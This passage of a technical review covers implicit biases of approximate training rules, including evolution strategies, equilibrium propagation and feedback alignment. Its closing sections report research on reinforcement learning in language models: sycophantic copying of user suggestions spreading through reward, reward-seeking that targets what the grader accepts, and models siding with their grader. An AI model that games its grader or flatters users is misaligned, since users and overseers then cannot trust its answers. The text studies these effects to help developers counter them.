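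Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the zeroth-order method's preference for flat solutions in simple models. In two kinds of linear classifier with 10,000 weights and fewer training examples than weights, the method reached similar training loss and test accuracy to gradient descent but found flatter solutions. When they trained the language model RoBERTa-Large on small text-classification tasks, however, both methods reduced an estimate of the Hessian's trace, and gradient descent usually reduced it further, with lower training loss and higher test accuracy. They suggest that large learning rates caused the reduction under gradient descent. A theoretical bias towards flatness therefore does not guarantee a flatter network than gradient descent would find.

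### A second limit on curvature

The random direction $u$ also adds noise, and this noise limits the curvature even when $\lambda$ is tiny. Suppose the loss has the same curvature $h$ in each of $d$ directions, and let $x$ be the distance vector from the minimum. One step changes $x$ to $x - \eta h\,(u \cdot x)\,u$, and the average squared length becomes

$$\mathbb E \lVert x_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 \big(1 - 2\eta h + (d+2)\,\eta^2 h^2\big).$$

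With zeroth-order training, the expected loss shrinks only if $\eta < 2/(dh + 2h)$, while ordinary gradient descent needs only $\eta < 2/h$. With $d = 1{,}000$ directions, the zeroth-order limit is about 1,000 times stricter. Since $dh$ is the trace of $H$, this limit depends on total curvature and not just on the sharpest direction.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability*, derive the exact limit for any $H$ and show that it lies between $2/(\operatorname{tr} H + 2S)$ and $2/\operatorname{tr} H$, where $S$ is the largest curvature. They also trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on part of CIFAR10, using the full training set at every step. In each network the curvature rose early in training and then settled near the predicted limit. When they increased the step size partway through a run of the convolutional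 network, the loss spiked and the trace dropped sharply, then climbed to the new, lower limit.

Momentum of 0.9 raises the maximum sharpness at which gradient descent is stable from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$. But it lowers the maximum trace at which the zeroth-order method is stable to about $0.2/\eta$, because momentum accumulates the noise as well as the gradient.

The stability limit comes from the step size, not the surrogate loss, so it remains when $\lambda$ is very small. Smoothing depends on $\lambda$ and still acts when the steps are very small. In the convolutional network, a large $\lambda$ kept the trace far below the stability limit, so smoothing appears to have controlled the curvature in those runs.

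### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies apply the same idea to a population. At each step, the method makes $N$ randomly perturbed copies of a model, measures a reward $R_i$ for each, and moves the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N Z_i\, u_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}} .$$

The copies are at $w + \sigma u_i$, so $\sigma$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

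Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses backpropagation to make a model's better-rewarded answers more probable. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on an arithmetic game called Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). After 300 steps of training on a single task, models trained with evolution strategies scored higher than those trained with GRPO on all four tasks, with 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown and 76.5% against 74.9% on chemistry.

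The resulting weights were very different. When Hoy and colleagues trained on the tasks one after another, with 100 evolution steps per task, evolution strategies moved the weights about a hundred times further than GRPO did. The distance closely matches a random walk. If the reward were the same everywhere, every step would be pure noise, and after $T$ steps with $d$ weights the expected squared distance would be $\alpha^2 T d/N$. With their values of $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and $d \approx 4 \times 10^9$, this gives:

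| After training on | Random walk, predicted distance | Evolution strategies, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Nearly all of the movement under evolution strategies was unrelated to the tasks. The updates from evolution strategies and GRPO were almost perpendicular, yet accuracy showed no significant drop along the straight line between the two resulting models. Both results fit a loss landscape with billions of nearly flat directions, along which evolution strategies drift and GRPO hardly moves.

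This is close to the opposite of degeneracy breaking, because fresh random draws at every step determine where the weights end up along the flat directions. Two runs with separate draws should therefore end up about as far apart as two independent random walks, roughly 123 units after the first task.

The wandering can hurt performance on other tasks, because directions that are flat for one task may matter for another. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% under GRPO. Evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions, scoring 81.9% against 78.4% for GRPO. Training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks.

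Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that a model can keep improving while every perturbed copy is worse than the model itself. They observed this when fine-tuning two language models of about seven billion weights with populations of 30, and when training a small digit classifier from scratch. In so many dimensions, all the perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers each copy's reward by about the same amount. Subtracting the mean reward removes this shared drop and leaves the differences that come from the gradient.

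Smaller perturbations sometimes produced copies that beat the original, but they made training much slower. Moving only towards the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than moving towards their weighted average. Dailey and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the reward is linear. With $d$ weights and $N$ copies, the average update has a component $\alpha$ along the gradient and a sideways component of about $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$, so averaging over more copies shrinks only the sideways component. But with seven billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways component is still about 15,000 times larger than the one along the gradient, giving a gradient alignment of 0.00007.

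Their measurements also show that evolution strategies moved the model into a less flat region, where its reward was more sensitive to perturbation. At the start of training, perturbing the model barely changed its average reward, but by step 500 on a Sudoku task, perturbations of the size used in training lowered it by several standard deviations. This does not contradict the smoothed-loss calculation, which compares solutions of equal reward. Testing that calculation would require training models to the same reward with both methods and comparing their sensitivity to perturbation.

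### Equilibrium propagation and the sign of the nudge

In equilibrium propagation, a network computes by settling into the state of lowest energy. The method lets the network settle once freely and once with a small force on the output, then changes the weights according to the difference between the two states. *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) introduced the rule for a vanishingly small force. The rule appeals to designers of analog hardware because the same physical process can compute both the output and the training signal.

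Let $E$ be the energy, $C$ the cost of the output, and $\beta$ the strength of the nudge. In the second phase the network minimises $E + \beta C$. A positive $\beta$ pulls the output towards the target and a negative one pushes it away. Write $F(\beta)$ for the lowest value of $E + \beta C$ at the current weights. Scellier, Ernoult and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Learning Algorithms for Analog Computing*, prove that the rule is exact gradient descent on

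$$\mathcal L_\beta = \frac{F(\beta) - F(0)}{\beta} .$$

The proof relies on each state being a minimum. A small change in a weight also shifts the state, but a small shift around a minimum has no first-order effect on the energy. The derivative of $F$ is therefore the derivative of $E$ with the state held fixed, which is what the rule measures.

The sign of the nudge $\beta$ determines whether this surrogate lies above or below the true cost. The free state is one candidate for minimising $E + \beta C$, so $F(\beta) \le F(0) + \beta C_{\text{free}}$. Subtracting $F(0)$ and dividing by $\beta$ gives $\mathcal L_\beta \le C_{\text{free}}$ when $\beta$ is positive, and the inequality reverses when $\beta$ is negative.

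The two-weight network shows the consequences. Give it input 1 and target 1, and let its energy measure how far each unit is from the value its input predicts:

$$E = \tfrac12 (h - w_1)^2 + \tfrac12 (o - w_2 h)^2, \qquad C = \tfrac12 (o - 1)^2 .$$

Left free, it settles at $h = w_1$ and $o = w_1 w_2$, the ordinary forward pass. Minimising over $h$ and $o$ with the nudge gives

$$\mathcal L_\beta = \frac{J}{1 + \beta\,(1 + w_2^2)} .$$

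With a positive nudge, training can lower the surrogate by enlarging $w_2$ without reducing the error. At $w = (0, 10)$ the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5, but for $\beta = 0.3$ the surrogate is only 0.016. A negative nudge penalises a large $w_2$ instead. All exact solutions have a surrogate loss of zero, so the nudge can affect only the path towards them. From $(0.1, 0.1)$, small steps lead to these solutions:

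| Nudge $\beta$ | Solution |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | $(1.00, 1.00)$ |
| 0.3 | $(0.97, 1.03)$ |
| −0.3 | $(1.06, 0.94)$ |

The effect on an easy problem is small, but on hard problems the sign can determine whether training works at all. Scellier and colleagues trained convolutional networks with four hidden layers on several image sets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They also tested centred nudging, which compares a positive with a negative nudge. Its surrogate is the average of the two one-sided surrogates, so their leading errors cancel. Test errors, averaged over three runs, were:

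| Rule | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive nudge | 72.6% | 89.4% | 83.9% |
| Negative nudge | 11.9% | 44.7% | 80.4% |
| Centred nudge | 11.1% | 37.0% | 3.5% |
| Exact gradient | 10.7% | 34.4% | 3.9% |

Unlike a low lower bound, a low upper bound guarantees a low cost. This helps explain why negative nudges usually did better than positive ones, but the failure on SVHN shows that the bound alone is not enough. Negative nudges again generally did better with different starting weights.

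Litman (2025), in *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles*, proves a similar result for networks whose states fluctuate randomly. In these networks, the rule follows the exact gradient of a difference in free energy for a nudge of any size.

Coupled learning fixes the output at a mixture of the free output and the target, instead of adding a cost to the energy. This seemingly minor change removes the surrogate. The output is no longer at a minimum, so the step in the proof that relied on this fails. Scellier and colleagues give an example in which one coupled learning update increases the squared error. On CIFAR100, centred coupled learning had a test error of 46.5%, compared with 37.0% for centred nudging.

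In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used the same form of energy as the example above in much larger networks. Fixing the output worked about as well as nudging on CIFAR100 but much worse on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet. With centred nudging, a ten-layer network reached a top-5 error of 13.23% on full-size ImageNet, close to backpropagation's 12.2%. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong if the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they do not show whether equally accurate networks trained with different nudges have different weights.

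### Truncated gradients in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so an error now may be due to a weight's effect many steps earlier. The exact gradient includes every path through time by which a weight affects the error. Models of learning in the brain usually keep only the paths that a synapse could track locally.

A small example shows how this can change the solution. At the first step, unit A receives the input through a weight $w_1$. At the second, unit B receives A's activity through a recurrent weight $w_2$, and B's activity is the output. This is again the two-weight network with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ as its target. A rule that ignores paths through other units updates $w_2$ correctly but never updates $w_1$, because A influences the output only through B:

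$$\dot w_1 = 0, \qquad \dot w_2 = w_1 r .$$

Starting from $(0.1, 0.1)$, exact gradient flow ends at $(1, 1)$, where the total curvature is 2. The truncated rule leaves the input weight at 0.1, so the recurrent weight has to grow to 10 to fit the data. The total curvature at that solution, $(0.1, 10)$, is 100. The truncated rule is not gradient descent on any loss function, because the mixed partial derivatives implied by its updates are unequal.

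Liu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in recurrent networks in *Beyond Accuracy* (2022). Networks trained with biologically plausible truncated rules generalised worse and more variably than those trained with the exact gradient, and they tended to approach regions of higher curvature. The gap in generalisation correlated with the curvature.

Their explanation is based on stability. Suppose a truncated update moves the weights along the sharpest direction by only a fraction $\rho$ of the exact gradient step. Gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, but the truncated rule can settle wherever it is below $2/(\rho\eta)$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the truncated rule can settle in minima up to four times as sharp. A larger learning rate should offset part of this effect.

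Approximating a training rule can raise or lower the curvature of the solution it reaches. Noise in zeroth-order updates makes sharp solutions less stable, but a truncated rule takes shorter steps, which makes them more stable.

Truncation doesn't always do harm. Scellier and colleagues also trained their settling networks by backpropagating through only the last few iterations of settling. The test error was 10.1% on CIFAR10 and 33.4% on CIFAR100, slightly lower than with the exact gradient. But their input stayed constant while the network settled, so the last iterations contained most of the information needed. This isn't true of tasks that depend on an input from long ago.

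### Nested optimisation

In nested training problems, an outer loop adjusts settings such as the learning rate, the example weights or the training data, while an inner loop trains a network under those settings. The outer gradient must account for how the inner solution responds to the settings. Calculating this response exactly takes a lot of compute, so practical methods backpropagate through only the last $K$ inner steps.

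Suppose there are two outer settings, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two inner weights that training pulls towards them. The inner loss has curvature 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, and the inner step size is 1. The outer goal is that the trained weights add up to 1, so every pair with $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ is a perfect solution. Once the inner weights have converged, each follows its setting exactly. A calculation that covers only $K$ steps, however, finds a response of 1 for the first weight and $1 - 0.9^K$ for the second. Outer training from zero then leads to different solutions:

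| Inner steps traced back, $K$ | Outer solution $(s_1, s_2)$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.91, 0.09)$ |
| 10 | $(0.61, 0.39)$ |
| 50 | $(0.50, 0.50)$ |
| all | $(0.50, 0.50)$ |

Truncation favours the setting whose effect appears quickly. For small $K$, the truncated update is not the gradient of any loss, although it is the true gradient under a fixed change of scale.

If we stop the inner training itself after $K$ steps from a fixed start, the same short calculation gives the exact gradient of a surrogate, the outer loss after $K$ steps. With $K = 1$ and inner weights starting at zero, the settings end at about $(0.99, 0.10)$. Training the inner weights to convergence under these settings would give a total of 1.09, which misses the target. So whether a shortened calculation has a surrogate loss depends on whether the inner training is shortened too.

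In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022), Vicol and colleagues found that the solution reached in bilevel optimization depends on how a method approximates the outer gradient and on whether it restarts the inner weights after each outer update. Without restarts, the inner weights can retain a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even when there are only a few outer parameters to carry it.

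### Do approximate rules favour solutions where they are accurate?

For rules with a surrogate loss $J + \Delta$, the sign of $\Delta$ determines whether training ends up where the approximation is good, as a generalisation of Refinetti and colleagues' finding would predict. Smoothing adds a positive $\Delta$ around a minimum, so it favours solutions where the surrogate is closest to the true loss. The same holds for a negative nudge in equilibrium propagation. A positive nudge makes $\Delta$ negative, so among weights with the same nonzero loss, training favours those where the surrogate is furthest below the true loss.

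The generalisation also fails if "accurate" means high gradient alignment, which is what it means for FA. In the recurrent example, training steadily lowers the truncated rule's alignment from 0.71 to 0.01 as the weights approach $(0.1, 10)$. In the nested example with $K = 1$, the alignment is 0.77 everywhere, so it cannot favour any solution. For evolution strategies, alignment depends mainly on the numbers of weights and copies. Noise correlation, which Kang and colleagues used to learn feedback weights, likewise becomes more accurate with more disturbances, without the forward weights having to adapt.

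In FA, the feedback stays fixed while the output weights turn towards it, which improves the approximation. The truncated rule has no comparable process, since nothing in its update of $w_2$ favours values that make the missing path less important.

Other rules with fixed random feedback might therefore behave like FA. *Forward Target Propagation* (As-Saquib, Abeer and colleagues, 2025) uses one random matrix to set a target for the first hidden layer, then passes that target forward through the ordinary weights. The paper reports steady alignment with the backpropagation gradient during training, but does not report which solutions separate runs reach.

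Swapping two units in the first hidden layer changes how they match the random matrix, so the rule can favour one order over another. Swapping two units in a later layer, along with their weights, also swaps their targets and updates, so the rule favours neither order. Separate runs that share the random matrix should therefore have similar units in the same positions in the first hidden layer, but not in later ones. Under DFA, this consistency should extend to every hidden layer, because each has its own fixed reference.

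## How solutions with equal loss differ

Two networks that fit the training data equally well may differ in their predictions on new inputs, in their hidden features, and in which parts of a task they learned first. The proofs about such differences for feedback alignment (FA) concern linear networks, where the number of hidden units is decisive.

### Too few hidden units

Garg and Vempala also worked out where FA comes to rest in their linear network, whose hidden weights $Z$ and output weights $W$ should multiply to a given matrix $Y$. With $n$ inputs, $r$ hidden units and feedback weights $C$, the weights stop moving when

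$$(Y - ZW)\,C^\top = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z^\top (Y - ZW) = 0 .$$

The first condition implies that the columns of $YC^\top$ are combinations of the columns of $Z$. If $Y$ has rank $r$ or more and $C$ is random, $YC^\top$ has $r$ independent columns. $Z$ has only $r$ columns, so the columns of the two matrices span the same space. The second condition makes $ZW$ the best approximation to $Y$ within that space. FA therefore ends with a function that depends only on $Y$ and $C$, whatever the starting weights.

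Gradient flow from random weights almost surely finds the best rank-$r$ approximation, which uses the $r$ singular vectors of $Y$ with the largest singular values. FA can use only $r$ random mixtures of all the singular vectors, with each vector weighted by its singular value.

Take one hidden unit and $Y = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, so that the input $(1,0)$ should give $(2,0)$ and the input $(0,1)$ should give $(0,1)$. The conditions above lead to these final networks:

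| Training | Output for $(1,0)$ | Output for $(0,1)$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 1 |
| FA, $C = (1, 1)$ | $(1.6, 0.4)$ | $(0.8, 0.2)$ | 1.6 |
| FA, $C = (1, -1)$ | $(1.6, -0.4)$ | $(-0.8, 0.2)$ | 1.6 |

The two FA networks have the same loss but compute different functions, and which one training reaches depends only on the feedback. Neither is a low-loss solution, since gradient flow reduces the error to 1. FA stops at a higher error because the output errors cancel when they are fed back. For the input $(1,0)$ and the feedback $(1,1)$, the two outputs are off by 0.4 in opposite directions, so the feedback sums them to zero.

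This problem disappears when the number of hidden units is at least the rank of $Y$. The columns of $YC^\top$ then span every column of $Y$, so the best approximation is $Y$ itself. Garg and Vempala prove that FA almost surely fits perfectly in this case if the entries of $C$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Some condition on $C$ is necessary, because a badly chosen feedback matrix could map the remaining error to zero.

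In simulations with 500-by-500 matrices and 50 hidden units, feedback alignment and gradient descent both reached the optimum when the target had rank 50. When the target had full rank, gradient descent still reached the optimum, but feedback alignment ended far from it.

The size of the gap depends on the singular values. In the theorem, the $r$ largest are all $1/\sqrt{2r}$ and the other $n-r$ are all $1/\sqrt{2(n-r)}$, so the squares in each group sum to 1/2. Gradient flow captures the first group and ends with an error of 0.5. Feedback alignment (FA) ends with an error of at least 0.74, with probability at least 0.99 over the random draw of the feedback, as long as $r$ exceeds some constant and is at most a fixed fraction of $n$.

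A single hidden unit shows where such a number comes from. When $n$ is large, the unit's feature has a component $R$ along the strongest singular vector, where $R$ is a standard normal number, and a component of about 1 spread over all the others. The error is then about

$$1 - \frac12\cdot\frac{R^2}{R^2 + 1},$$

or 0.75 for $R = 1$. A lucky draw of $R = 3$ would bring it down to 0.55, which is why the theorem needs more than a few hidden units. Luck averages out over many random mixtures.

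### Similar error, unrelated features

A large gap in features does not require a large gap in error. For one hidden unit, Garg and Vempala consider a target with one singular value of 1 and $n-1$ singular values of $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. For large enough $n$ and with probability at least 0.99,

$$\text{error}_{\text{FA}} \le \Big(1 + \frac{2}{\epsilon^2 n}\Big)\,\text{error}_{\text{GD}}, \qquad \lvert\cos(Z_{\text{FA}}, Z_{\text{GD}})\rvert \le \frac{4}{\epsilon\sqrt n} .$$

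With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $n = 10{,}000$, FA's error is at most 0.08% higher than gradient descent's, but the cosine between their hidden weights is at most 0.08, so the two networks respond to nearly perpendicular directions of the input.

The result is limited evidence about networks that fit well. The total squared size of this target is about 2,501, of which the best single feature captures 1. The two networks have similar error because both fit almost none of the target, and a feature that captures nothing would have nearly the same error. Garg and Vempala point out that in this problem the features can diverge at similar error only when the best possible error is large. If a perfect fit exists and the number of hidden units equals the rank of $Y$, both rules end with hidden weights that span the same space. Garg and Vempala leave open whether nonlinear networks can have very different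 features when both fit well.

Networks with the same outputs can also differ in the signs of their weights. Robertson and Koyejo describe a conservation law that can keep output weights from taking the opposite sign to their feedback weights. They connect it to Dale's principle, the observation that a neuron's outgoing connections tend to stay either excitatory or inhibitory. The loss does not require this, because a network that violates the principle may fit just as well.

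### Which parts of a task come first

The order of learning matters when training stops before the fit is perfect. Large singular values in the relation between inputs and targets usually reflect real structure and small ones often reflect noise, so if a network learns the large ones first, stopping early can leave out the noise. Gradient descent from small weights learns in this order, according to the growth laws for deep matrix factorisation.

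Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether FA shares it. They assumed that the starting weights and the feedback matrix both line up with the singular vectors of the data. Ordinary random feedback does not do this, but under the assumption a two-layer network splits into separate copies of the two-weight network, one for each singular value $\lambda$, which replaces 1 as the target for $w_1 w_2$. The conserved quantity, divided by $b$, is $K = w_2 - w_1^2/(2b)$. For positive $b$, the hidden weight therefore obeys an equation of its own:

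$$\dot w_1 = -\tfrac12\big(w_1^3 + 2bK\,w_1 - 2b\lambda\big).$$

When $K = 0$, the weights have only one equilibrium, $w_1 = (2b\lambda)^{1/3}$, and near it the error shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda^{2/3}$, so a component eight times as large converges four times as fast. Girotti and colleagues therefore recommend drawing only the first layer at random and setting the second to $w_2 = w_1^2/(2b)$. This makes $K$ zero and ensures that the product $w_1 w_2$ approaches its target steadily. Starting all the weights at zero has the same effect.

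This scheme learns the components in the right order, but the order is much less pronounced than under gradient flow. Suppose one component has size 2, another has size 1, and $b = 1$. When half of the first component has been learned, FA from zero weights has learned 0.18 of the second, while gradient flow from balanced weights with products of 0.001 has learned only 0.04. Two networks stopped at that point would agree on the first component, but the one trained by FA would have learned over four times as much of the second.

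For strongly negative $K$, Girotti and colleagues found the reverse order. The cubic then has three roots $r_1 < r_2 < r_3$, of which the middle one is unstable. If a run starts a tiny distance $e^{-\delta}$ from $r_2$, the distance grows exponentially, and the run leaves after a time of about

$$\frac{2\,\delta}{(r_3 - r_2)(r_2 - r_1)} .$$

This time increases with $\lambda$, so the small components move first. With $b = 1$, $K = -3$ and a starting distance of one millionth, a component of size 1 leaves after about 4.9 units of time and one of size 2 after about 6.3. Girotti and colleagues call this implicit anti-regularisation because it favours the parts of the data most likely to be noise.

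The name is probably too alarming. All three roots of the cubic, including the unstable one, satisfy $w_1 w_2 = \lambda$, so a run that starts near $r_2$ starts with an almost perfect fit. Only the move from a misaligned solution to a stable one happens in reverse order, and the error rises temporarily along the way. Stopping training partway through this move could hurt the network, but the network is hardly learning noise before signal.

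Such starts are also rare. $K$ must be below $-\tfrac32\lambda^{2/3}$ when $b = 1$, and the hidden weight must start very close to the unstable root. For a component of size 8, $K$ must be below −6, and the output weight at the unstable root is then below −4. Girotti and colleagues say that the phenomenon is unlikely from random starts and becomes less likely as the components grow.

They also trained linear autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input, on 1,000 synthetic points. Each point had 20 coordinates generated from five hidden variables, with variances from 4 down to ¼. The weights started at about $10^{-5}$, and the runs used 15 different draws of ordinary random feedback. FA learned much faster than gradient descent, which in the three-layer network had not begun to learn when the experiment ended. Starting near zero favours FA in this comparison, because gradient descent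 barely moves when the weights are that small. The three-layer FA runs gave only weak evidence that the components were learned one after another.

### Equal scores in larger networks

Outside FA, there is better evidence that models with similar training scores can differ in ways that matter. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Within a set, accuracy was nearly identical on ordinary test images but varied far more on some kinds of corrupted image, such as pixelated ones. Ordinary testing therefore could not have identified which models would do better on those corrupted images.

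*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), by Hong Liu and colleagues, compares language models that have the same pretraining loss. They used simplified languages, where a model can reach the lowest possible pretraining loss, and varied the model size, the training algorithm, and how long training continued after the loss had converged. The models performed differently on later tasks despite their equal loss, and those at flatter solutions did better.

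In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers, who usually judge an optimiser by how fast it lowers the loss, could also design optimisers to favour solutions with a desired property, for example networks that forget less when they learn a new task. This would be possible because optimisers differ in the kind of solution they find. The paper argues for a research programme, and its supporting examples are fairly small.

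### Different motives, the same reward

Reinforcement learning has a similar degeneracy. A language model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more probable. If the score depends only on the final answer, a model that solves the problem and one that has learned what the grader accepts may earn the same reward. They would behave differently if the grader were wrong or absent, so AI safety researchers want to know which one training produces.

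Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's answers, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes an answer's probability. Since the probabilities still add up to one, $\omega$ averages 1, and a short calculation gives

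$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb E[\omega\,\Delta s] .$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The second term accounts for changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer itself.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones agree with a hint in the question. If an update makes every right answer 20% more probable and every wrong one 20% less, agreement with the hint rises from 60% to 64%, even though the update treats all right answers alike. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They confirmed it in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers each, in which a hidden quality determined the reward and a trait was only correlated with it. The trait spread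 when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

Their main experiment concerned sycophancy, here the tendency to adopt a user's suggestion. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right from 10% to 90% between runs, with three runs per setting and 100 updates per run. They tested on 512 questions with wrong suggestions, and measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong option.

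| Suggestion correct in training | Effect of a wrong suggestion after training |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | near zero |
| 10% or 25% | near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | the model adopts almost every one |

Copying spread in these runs because it increased reward during training, even if nobody meant to reward it. The example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a random guess, and a weak model can raise its reward by copying it. The experiment also did not compare models with equal reward. When suggestions are right 90% of the time, pure copying gets an average reward of 0.9, while perfect arithmetic would get 1. The two strategies would get exactly equal reward only if the suggestions were always right.

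In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-weight model while it trained on word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively generally became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, but accuracy kept improving afterward.

The covariance closely matched the measured changes in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.98 from step to step in the second. The equation is an identity that must hold for any update, so the match shows that the covariance can be estimated well from samples but isn't evidence for a theory of training. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the model's probabilities after the step, so the equation can only account for changes after they happen. To counter an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues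 suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, which would replace an implicit preference with an explicit one.

### Which traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help developers identify and act on the pressures that make misaligned traits spread.

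Predicting which solution training will select requires further assumptions about how traits earn reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that increases reward only on coding tasks isn't reinforced by training on other tasks, whereas trying to work out what the grader will reward can increase reward on all of them. In the model, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, it dominates by the end if the training tasks are diverse enough. On a log-log plot of its initial frequency against task diversity, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't. The toy model can show that this mechanism is possible, but not whether it operates in a real training run.

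Two tests on language models gave different results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run and used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader and some other authority wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many respects, so both results can be right.

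Chance can also play a large part where the reward leaves something undetermined. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own reward for each answer. Thirty runs used one wording of the request for a reward, and thirty used another. The runs ended with very different personalities, including one loyal to a political party and others that claimed to have feelings. Zhong calls it a toy project, and because each run set its own rewards, it does not show what happens when different personalities earn the same reward.

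Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning with checkable answers allows the wording of a model's reasoning to drift without limit, while training on example texts does not. In Koller's experiments, the wording drifted when the task was new to the model. Koller also proves that restricting the drift restricts the expected reward, so the drifted wording is not simply one of many equally good options, even if only the final answer counts.

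### Selection by reward and selection by the training rule

All of this selection would happen with exact gradients. In reinforcement learning, a trait spreads because answers that show it earn more reward on average, and changing the reward or the tasks can reverse the effect. Under feedback alignment, redrawing the feedback weights is enough to change which solution training favours, even with the same data and loss.

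Selection by reward also stops when the rewards become equal. GRPO, the algorithm Soubki and colleagues used in their experiments, compares each answer with others to the same question. If all of them earn the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. So the reward favors a motive earlier in training, while that motive still accompanies better answers, and the motive can then persist because nothing in the reward removes it.

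The Price equation does not separate the two kinds of selection, because $\omega$ includes every change in an answer's probability, whatever caused it. If someone trained a language model with an approximate gradient, a preference that came from the approximation would appear in the same covariance. Separating them would require comparing two updates from the same weights, with the same sampled answers and rewards, one using the exact gradient and the other the approximation. Any difference in $\omega$ would come from the training rule.
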